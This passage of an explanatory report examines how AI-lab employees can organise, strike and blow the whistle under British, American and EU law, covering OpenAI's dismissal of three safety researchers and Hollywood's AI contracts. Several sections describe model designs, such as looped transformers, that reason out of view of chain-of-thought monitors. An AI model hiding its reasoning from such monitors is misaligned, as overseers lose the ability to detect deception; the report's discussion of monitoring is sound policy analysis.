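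The procedure can also be slow. The CWU applied over the Apple shop in May 2025, and 88 people voted in March 2026, after disputes about who was in the unit and how the union could reach them. The Committee declared the result in June. At that pace DeepMind's staff would vote in September 2027, although the process can be much shorter if the employer contests less. A union that loses generally has to wait three years before it can apply again for much the same unit.

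### Pay, hours and holidays

If the unions win recognition, Google must negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays. It may agree to discuss other subjects, but the Committee cannot make it do so. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind already relies on this limit, arguing on legal grounds that staff can bargain about holiday pay and hours but not about which contracts or technologies they work on. Unite anticipates the objection in its answers to Google employees' questions, which include "Isn't recognition for just pay, hours & holidays too limiting?"

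Even on pay, the law requires Google to negotiate but not to agree. A recognised union can demand information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects for which it is recognised, so it could not use this right to see a Pentagon contract. British law also presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding between union and employer unless it states otherwise in writing. However, terms about a person's own job can become part of their employment contract, which a court will enforce. A right to refuse certain projects could be included in this way. A promise never to build weapons fits less easily into an employment contract because it concerns the company's conduct, not the terms of anyone's job.

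Staff could strike for demands they cannot win by bargaining. A strike does not require union recognition, but the union must hold a ballot, give notice and have a "trade dispute" with the employer. The 1992 Act defines this as a dispute that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work, or discipline. If a strike falls outside this definition, the employer can get an injunction and sue the union, and the strikers lose much of their protection against dismissal.

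British judges considered a similar conflict in *BBC v Hearn* (1977), in which a broadcasting union threatened to block the broadcast of the Cup Final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind's staff are asking for something very similar.

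Later judges narrowed what counts as a trade dispute. In a 1982 case about the ship *Universe Sentinel*, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write it into contracts. In *Mercury v Scott-Garner* (1983), telephone engineers refused to connect a private competitor to British Telecom's network. They said they feared for their jobs, but the Court of Appeal thought the dispute was mainly part of their union's campaign against government policy.

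The most helpful precedent for the London staff is a 2003 House of Lords ruling that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they disagreed with their employer about what their jobs required. A DeepMind engineer ordered to adapt Gemini for a military customer could argue the same. A strike to protect engineers from discipline for refusing such an order therefore has a reasonable chance of being lawful, but a strike to make Google cancel the contract probably does not. A judge would also look at how the union had described its aims, and Google's lawyers would surely quote the CWU's public call for Google to "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts".

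### What American law protects

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs there belong to a union, against 10 per cent in other jobs. Even without a union, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects American employees who engage in "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, which usually means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out because their workshop was bitterly cold.

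Whether American labour law protects employees who protest depends on what they complain about and how they do it. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes, because the leaflets did not mention their dispute with the station over renewing the union's contract. Engineers who denounced a model as dangerous without connecting it to their own work could face a similar ruling. "Research strikes" are also risky, because the law protects people who stop work altogether, but generally not those who stay on the payroll and refuse only some of their tasks.

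A union that wins a majority of the votes cast in an election can require the employer to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". These are mandatory subjects. Other lawful subjects are permissive, which means that either side may raise them but neither may hold up an agreement by insisting on them. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had stopped serving a nursing home after a dispute over fees and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain about the effects on the cleaners but not about its decision to drop the customer. An AI company makes the same kind of decision when it takes on the Pentagon as a customer.

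The entries below show roughly how the two countries' rules would apply to the demands made in London. They are interpretations of precedent, because no court has yet ruled on demands like these from AI staff.

| Demand | Must a British employer bargain? | Lawful ground for a British strike? | Must a US employer bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual right to refuse projects | No | Arguable | Arguable, as a rule on duties and discipline |
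| Independent ethics body | No | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Restored weapons pledge | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| End to military contracts | No | Probably not | No |

An American union that struck to end a military contract could also be accused of an illegal secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a neutral business to stop dealing with someone else. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that dockworkers had engaged in such a boycott when they refused to unload Soviet cargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Google's staff could answer that Google is not neutral, since they object to its own decision to sell to the military.

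The Act also excludes many of the people whose departure would most hurt a company. It does not protect managers who shape company policy or supervisors, who include anyone using independent judgment to assign or direct other people's work. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court counted professors as managers because they controlled courses, grading and admissions. A senior researcher who leads a team or decides what a laboratory trains next may also be excluded, and the company could then dismiss that person for organising.

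A company cannot solve the problem by setting up its own staff council either, because the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or fund a body that deals with them over working conditions. Congress wrote this rule in response to the company unions that employers controlled in the 1930s. A council that discussed only model safety might fall outside the ban, but it would need to avoid subjects such as staffing and discipline.

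An employer may not dismiss people for a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) it has been free to hire permanent replacements. The strikers remain entitled to return when suitable posts open up, which may take a long time. But if they struck over the employer's breach of labour law, the employer must give them their jobs back.

### Scott Alexander's case for an informal union

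Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that staff at AI companies should organise anyway and that most of them need not seek formal recognition. Like Belfield, he starts from the scarcity of researchers. He argues that labour law matters most to workers who are easy to replace, whereas a company facing a walkout by a dozen leading researchers will want to negotiate whether or not the law requires it. He writes that two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would count as concerted activity, and that they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

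He thinks many safety questions are also workplace questions, such as whistleblower protection, audits and the staffing of safety teams. His best example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. This would automate the researchers' own jobs, so it might worry even colleagues who care little about safety. There is some precedent for treating a public issue this way. The Communications Workers of America, an American union despite the similar name, says it won an agreement protecting Google workers' right to discuss the government's antitrust case against the company. According to the union, its local president argued that the outcome could affect their work "dramatically". But a right to discuss an issue does not make it a mandatory subject of bargaining. A union could bargain over layoffs caused by automation, but probably not over a limit on how capable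 a model may become.

Alexander concedes that staff who strike over a purely moral question lose their protection against dismissal. He doubts that this matters much, because replacing dozens of top researchers would be slow and the dismissals would make national news. OpenAI's staff had this leverage in 2023, when nearly all of them acted together, but the small group that Google dismissed over Project Nimbus in 2024 had little of it. His reasoning applies best to senior researchers, who are also the most likely to count as supervisors or managers. For them, an organisation would mainly serve to ensure that others walk out at the same time.

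He also addresses employees who already trust their managers. A company's safety promises are hard to believe when nobody inside can enforce them, and a staff organisation that could investigate and publicise broken promises would make the company's commitments more credible. It could, for instance, hold companies to a date for giving outside evaluators close to the access employees have, or press them to disclose how they divide their computing power. This may be the most practical part of the proposal, since it needs neither a strike nor a bargaining right. The organisation would have to be independent, though, because if executives paid for it and it also took up working conditions, it could break the ban on employer-dominated organisations.

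Organising of this kind has barely begun in public. Alexander mentions one group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more. He gives no membership figures and names no company where it has won anything.

### Could staff at rival companies agree to slow down?

The boldest part of the proposal is that unions at competing laboratories could coordinate. In Alexander's scenario, OpenAI's managers order a switch to a looped transformer, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Staff object, and Sam Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first. The OpenAI union then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike against the same design. If it would, neither company needs to fear that the other will build it first. The two unions might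 even draft the start of a pause agreement and force it on their employers. Alexander thinks they could do this because negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies.

This is generally correct. Congress exempted unions from much of antitrust law because otherwise any strike for higher wages might be an illegal conspiracy. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) that the exemption covers a union that acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups". Two later cases show what happens when businesses become involved.

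In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electrical workers' union in New York City got local contractors to buy equipment only from manufacturers that employed its members, and got those manufacturers to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed them. The businesses joined willingly, shut out competitors from elsewhere and raised prices. The Supreme Court accepted that the union might lawfully have achieved much the same by itself, but held that it lost its antitrust exemption because it had helped businesses control a market.

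In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company alleged that the miners' union had agreed with large operators to impose their wage scale on smaller ones, which could not afford it. The Court held that a union may seek the same wages from every employer as a matter of its own policy, but forfeits its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those terms on others. The alleged agreement was not exempt even though it concerned wages, which are central to what unions do.

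These rulings might protect a pact made by staff alone. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to build looped transformers, with no encouragement from either company, *Allen Bradley* would support their case. They would still have to persuade a court that model design is a labour matter, and the exemption may not extend that far. The pact would be harder to defend if research directors or founders took part, because a court could treat them as acting for the companies.

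The legal risk is much greater when the strike threat is most useful to executives. If Altman privately welcomes the threat, and his counterpart at Anthropic does too, the unions are carrying messages between competitors who may not lawfully make the deal themselves, which is close to *Allen Bradley*. If OpenAI agrees to pause on condition that the union imposes the same pause on Anthropic, the agreement is close to *Pennington*. Even without the antitrust exemption, a court would still have to find that the pact unlawfully restrained trade. The companies could argue that safety justified it, but they would be defending an agreement between competitors to hold back a product.

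Alexander admits in a footnote that his example may "straddle the border of legality", especially if it looked like a tacit agreement between two chief executives. He would welcome a test case, because the lawsuit might not end before human-level AI arrives and any penalty would probably be weak. He may underestimate the legal risk, since companies that lose business to an illegal agreement can claim three times their damages. American law restricts injunctions in labour disputes, but a judge who decided that the pact was not really about labour could issue one long before any trial.

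Each group of staff would be safer demanding the same clause from its own employer, as its own policy and without a promise from any company about its competitors. *Pennington* expressly allows this for wages. But each employer could refuse to bargain at all over a clause on model design, and an employer that feared its competitors would have a strong reason to refuse.

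## Are employees who speak out protected, and what does their information achieve?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop their models in secret, and a regulator or a court can only judge what it hears about. Even invited inspectors do not see everything. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that in autumn 2026 Anthropic promised "employee-like access" to staff of METR, the safety nonprofit, but excluded model architectures from what its employees should share with them. The people who work on a risky design may therefore be the only ones who can warn anyone about it.

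An employee usually raises a concern with a manager first. If nothing happens, the employee can go to the board, an outside evaluator, a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. A regulator can investigate and a legislature can change the law, but evaluators and journalists have to persuade others to act. The company controls the employee's job, often their shares, and sometimes what they may say after leaving.

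### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until about the start of October 2026. They worried that people were losing the ability to monitor how AI models reason. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which researchers read for signs of deception or planned misbehaviour. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already uses a looped design, which may hide more of its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its safety documentation for Astra. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but critics feared that later models would use much more looping.

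Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

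On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the details. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The researchers and Greenblatt all deny leaking anything.

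By their account, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of the reasons in writing. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove that access, and that she reported her mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to tell what Wang did wrong. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for his warnings about monitorability. In a post quoted by the Associated Press (2026), Balesni wrote that all three had put safety above "the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

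In a statement on 9 October, reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what the breach was, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private. Its spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

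Both sides agree that the three had pressed OpenAI on safety, that Korbak's job involved working with METR, and that OpenAI dismissed them after an investigation into the handling of information. Outsiders cannot check what the investigators found, who spoke to The Information, or whether OpenAI tolerated the same conduct from less critical colleagues. Evidence on the last point would be especially useful, and a court could order OpenAI to produce it. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the accusations "now seem to be false", but he gives no evidence. Understanding AI more cautiously observes that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it. But Zvi Mowshowitz concedes on his blog thezvi that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may also have legal and ethical grounds for not disclosing them.

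Some of the distrust comes from earlier cases. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. These cases give employees reason for suspicion, but they do not establish what happened in October.

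The three researchers then wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, preserve monitorability and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI stood by the dismissals but endorsed the recommendations, and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and he considers clear rules on outside contact an important early test. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If that fear spreads, staff could be reluctant to share information with the embedded assessors.

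### Contracts that forbid criticism

A company can also restrain people after they leave through a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to make this promise for life or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues write that he stood to lose nearly $2 million by refusing. After press coverage, OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from the promise.

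Kokotajlo also signed "Right to Warn", a June 2024 letter on AI risk. Its signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared came from practices that were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The following year, California enacted protections for AI employees, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced a federal bill. The letter probably helped draw legislators' attention to the issue. Neither measure requires companies to provide a channel to an independent organisation.

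Two years later, people who had resigned over military contracts made DeepMind's version of the clause public. Sofia Liguori, whose last day was 20 October 2026, told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She also made her employment agreement public, according to Steinhorn. Andreas Kirsch, who had resigned earlier that month, posted the text of the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he said the clause had no exemption for legally protected disclosures. He had raised this with the company in September through a formal disclosure, but nothing had changed.

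The publicity got a quicker response. Current staff checked their own contracts, and dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce it against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts. Steinhorn reports that existing contracts still contained it, although by 1 December Google was looking to amend them too. Google could withdraw the embarrassing clause without giving up a customer, but it changed nothing about the military work that was Liguori's main complaint.

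British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This helps workers who report a danger to health or a breach of the law, but it does less for those who think a lawful Pentagon contract is wrong, because a moral objection may not count as a protected disclosure. Few employees would want to fight Google in court over whether a disclosure was protected. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one employee told The Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause could serve to "intimidate people".

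### An engineer, an evaluator and a lawful design

Suppose an engineer believes a new model architecture will make dangerous behaviour much harder to detect. The design breaks no law. Her managers dismiss her concern, so she describes the design to an outside evaluator, and the company fires her for it. Whether a whistleblower law protects her depends on who she is, what she reported and whom she told.

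California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who only designs architectures might not. Covered employees may report violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues criticise as too high. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the law does not list outside evaluators.

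SB 53 forbids developers to punish these reports or to use contracts to prevent them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The three OpenAI researchers might have a claim based on what they told their managers, even if their messages to Greenblatt were not protected. They would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitorability created a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have to prove its case in court, with evidence it has so far kept private.

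Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect a wider range of warnings, including reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security even if nobody had broken the law. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also ban forced arbitration in these cases. But it does not clearly protect a report to an outside evaluator. Lawyers could argue that an evaluator hired by the company is part of the employer's own investigation, but relying on that argument would be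 risky for an employee.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by early November 2026. In June 2026, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he also tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Lawmakers were still working on the defence bill in late November and hoped to finish it by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). If they leave the amendment out, the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bill in January, when a new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies. Grassley's proposal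 already has support from both parties, so it could still pass after the change of control.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to such reports from August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. This could help the engineer, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But if her company had done that properly and still chosen the design, she might have nothing to report. The directive also works through the national laws of member states, so it offers little practical protection to an engineer in California or in Britain, which has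 left the EU.

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 suits this case better. It covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone has broken a law. If the employer has authorised a procedure for reporting to an outside body, a report made that way counts as a report to the employer. Without such a procedure, a worker who reports to an outsider must meet stricter conditions.

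| Law | Could she report a lawful design? | Would it protect a report to an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the danger reached the catastrophic threshold | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if the danger was substantial and specific | Doubtful |
| EU whistleblower directive | Only if the design defeated the purpose of the AI Act | Only if the company used the evaluator as its reporting channel, or under the strict rules for going public |
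| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Yes, if it was likely to endanger health or safety | Yes, under a procedure authorised by the employer; otherwise on strict conditions |

These are interpretations, and courts have not yet applied the laws to such a case. On this reading, an American engineer would be safer reporting to an official than to an evaluator, even though the evaluator might understand the problem much faster. She could also face a claim for disclosing trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity for confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law, so again it would not cover disclosures about a lawful design.

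Legislators could close much of this gap by adding qualified safety evaluators to the list of people to whom employees may report. Even without a new law, companies could give staff written permission to discuss specified subjects with named evaluators. OpenAI's fired researchers asked for clear rules of this kind. Such rules would also protect the company, because everyone would know which information must stay secret.

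### Should worried employees quit?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after four months there and published his reasons. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, though he kept equity in OpenAI (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*).

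Coxon revealed no specific wrongdoing and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He reported that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people voiced fears in private that they played down in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply made Coxon's account harder to dismiss as the view of one disillusioned newcomer.

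According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face attack helped persuade Coxon, and his resignation brought the subject to people outside the field, including lawmakers. Within days, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed pacing the development of frontier AI and promised more access for outside evaluators. Coxon's post probably added to the pressure, but the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had already appeared in July and the attack itself had alarmed the public, so it is impossible to say how much difference he made.

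Coxon's resignation renewed an argument among safety-minded employees about whether to leave or stay and push for change. People who leave can speak more freely, stop contributing to work they consider dangerous, and show that they believe their own warning. They also lose access to new information, and the company may replace them with somebody less worried. Coxon wrote that colleagues at Anthropic understood the risks but stayed because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. That reasoning could keep a conscientious person at any company, whatever it did. In the posts translated by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions, but he did not tell them all to resign.

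There is some evidence for both positions. By May 2024, according to Transformer, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI, including two who were dismissed. One of the eight, Jan Leike, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. He complained that the team was "struggling for compute". After he left, OpenAI closed the team and spread its work among other groups. The public learned from the departures that something was wrong, but fewer people remained inside the company to fix it. Korbak stayed, and his work with METR helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then dismissed him, so staying did not preserve his influence either.

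Alexander gives practical advice to both sides without choosing one. He recommends that people who plan to blow the whistle or resign first consult Psst, a nonprofit that offers legal advice to tech workers. He warns that companies sometimes check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to disclose it may return to it many times. He also considers it a classic mistake to complain internally and then leak the same concern, since the company can easily connect the two. This creates a dilemma in California, where an internal complaint is one of the few ways for an employee to gain protection under SB 53. The anonymous channel that large developers must provide only partly solves this, because if only three people know about a problem, the company can work out who reported it even when the software hides their name.

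Alexander's contacts also suggest that employees could threaten to resign unless the company makes a specific change, rather than simply staying or leaving. That change might be publishing rules on contact with evaluators. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's personnel department already treats departures as a major concern. Liguori and Kirsch resigned within weeks of each other, and their publicity led to changes in the non-disparagement clause, but they could no longer threaten to leave as a way to bargain over the military contracts.

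## Can other workers and the wider public organise, and will their leverage last?

Most people affected by AI do not work for a frontier developer. A translator who loses clients to ChatGPT, or a parent who worries about where AI is heading, cannot put pressure on a developer by threatening to walk out. Such people far outnumber AI researchers, and in a democracy they can vote, but their numbers also make it harder for them to act together.

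### Why small groups organise more easily

The American economist Mancur Olson explained this difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which dealt with benefits that reach everyone in a group, including people who did nothing to obtain them. A tariff that protects a whole industry is one example. Suppose the benefit costs C to win and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member would pay the entire cost alone only if F × V exceeded C. Somebody in a small group may have that much at stake, but nobody in a large group does. Each member of a large group is better off leaving the work to others, so the group may never organise even though all its members want the same thing.

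Suppose a safety law would be worth $10 billion in total to 100 million citizens and would cost five AI companies $10 billion, and that a decisive lobbying campaign costs $50 million. Each citizen would gain $100, too little to justify funding a campaign alone. Each company would lose $2 billion, so any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign against the law. Real AI companies are less united (Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, for example), and Olson's argument applies to them only when they want the same outcome.

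Olson thought that large groups overcome the problem mainly when membership is compulsory or brings a private benefit that outsiders don't get, which he called a selective incentive. A union might offer insurance or legal help, and its political influence is then a by-product of people joining for other reasons. This helps explain why unions are among the few mass organisations pressing employers over AI, and why their demands mostly concern their members' jobs.

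Few workers belong to a union. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 9.9 per cent of American employees were union members in 2024, down from 20.1 per cent in 1983. The rate was 32.2 per cent in the public sector but 5.9 per cent in private companies, where most of the jobs are. In Britain the overall rate was about 22 per cent.

### Hollywood's contracts

Screenwriters are an exception, because their union, the Writers Guild of America, bargains for nearly everyone who writes for the major American studios. In 2023 they struck for 148 days, according to Rutgers. The resulting contract forbids studios from crediting an AI system as a writer or making writers use one, and it requires studios to tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated. DLA Piper (2023) noted that the contract also left the guild free to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI.

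The Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one duty, according to the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The studios did not agree to pay, and the contract does not prohibit such training, as Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) points out.

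Writers approved the deal by more than 90 per cent, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. It runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual. Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the negotiators accepted the extra year to get additional contributions to the members' health fund, which should total at least $321 million. Much as Olson would have expected, the guild gave up an earlier chance to reopen the AI terms to secure health cover, which helps to hold the union together.

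The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of its members. Its 2026 contract goes further than the writers' contract by limiting what studios may do. Producers may use a performer generated entirely by AI only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve Four-Year Deal With AI Terms and Pension Merger* (2026). The union expects this wording and an arbitration clause to limit such performers to a handful of cases, though much will depend on how arbitrators interpret "significant". The contract won 91.4 per cent of the vote, but members gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030, as RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports.

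Both contracts bind only the studios. When a studio licenses scripts to a developer, the studio must notify the guild, but the developer owes the guild no notice or explanation. If a developer trains on scripts without a licence, nobody has to notify the guild. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so they, not the writers, would normally decide whether to sue. The contracts could still affect developers indirectly. If the guild eventually won writers a share of licensing fees, studios would probably charge more for training data. The actors' limits on synthetic performers also reduce the market for such performers. Neither effect gives writers or actors a say in how a developer builds a model.

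Other unions have begun to negotiate over AI. A strike by New York nurses, which began in January and lasted over a month at one hospital system, ended in a settlement that included AI safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Staff at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, voted by 97 per cent for a contract with new AI protections, according to their union, SEIU 1021. Their employers can decide how they use an AI product but have little influence over its maker.

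### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

A union can reach far more workplaces through legislation than through contracts. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which represents 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, sponsored a bill to stop employers from letting software fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first version in October 2025. He shared its author's concerns but considered the rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

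The federation returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, which passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to a California State Senate press release. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

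From 2027, California employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the output of an automated system. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check its output against other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. The employer must discard any output the reviewer cannot corroborate, and must tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* lists what the unions gave up after the veto of the 2025 bill. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and usually required employers to give notice before using such a system.

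The law binds employers that use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic must follow it when they dismiss their own staff in California, but it puts no duty on them as makers of the models that other employers use. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft defined an employer as anyone who directly or indirectly controls pay, hours or working conditions, and a company that only sells software does not control these. The penalty is also small. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) put it at $500 shortly before Newsom signed the bill.

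A companion law, SB 951, may be more useful to people who want to hold developers to account, although it too applies to employers. When AI wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer must state how many people will lose their jobs, which tasks it is automating and what type of technology it is using. The state will publish summaries, which will give legislators and voters evidence about job losses that does not come from AI companies. This evidence will be incomplete, because employers can often attribute layoffs to weak sales, and because the notices cover only mass layoffs, not decisions to stop hiring.

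### Workers with different interests

The Progressive Post's *Regulating AI* argues that data scientists, engineers, consumers and ordinary citizens are all workers, and it calls for international unions to act as a counterweight to large technology companies. But AI development harms some workers' livelihoods and creates jobs for others. Construction unions have good reason to welcome data centres, which need many electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople. When OpenAI announced a data-centre campus in Saline Township, Michigan, in October 2025, it promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs. A union that expects years of work from such projects is unlikely to campaign for a slowdown, even if its members share the general unease about AI.

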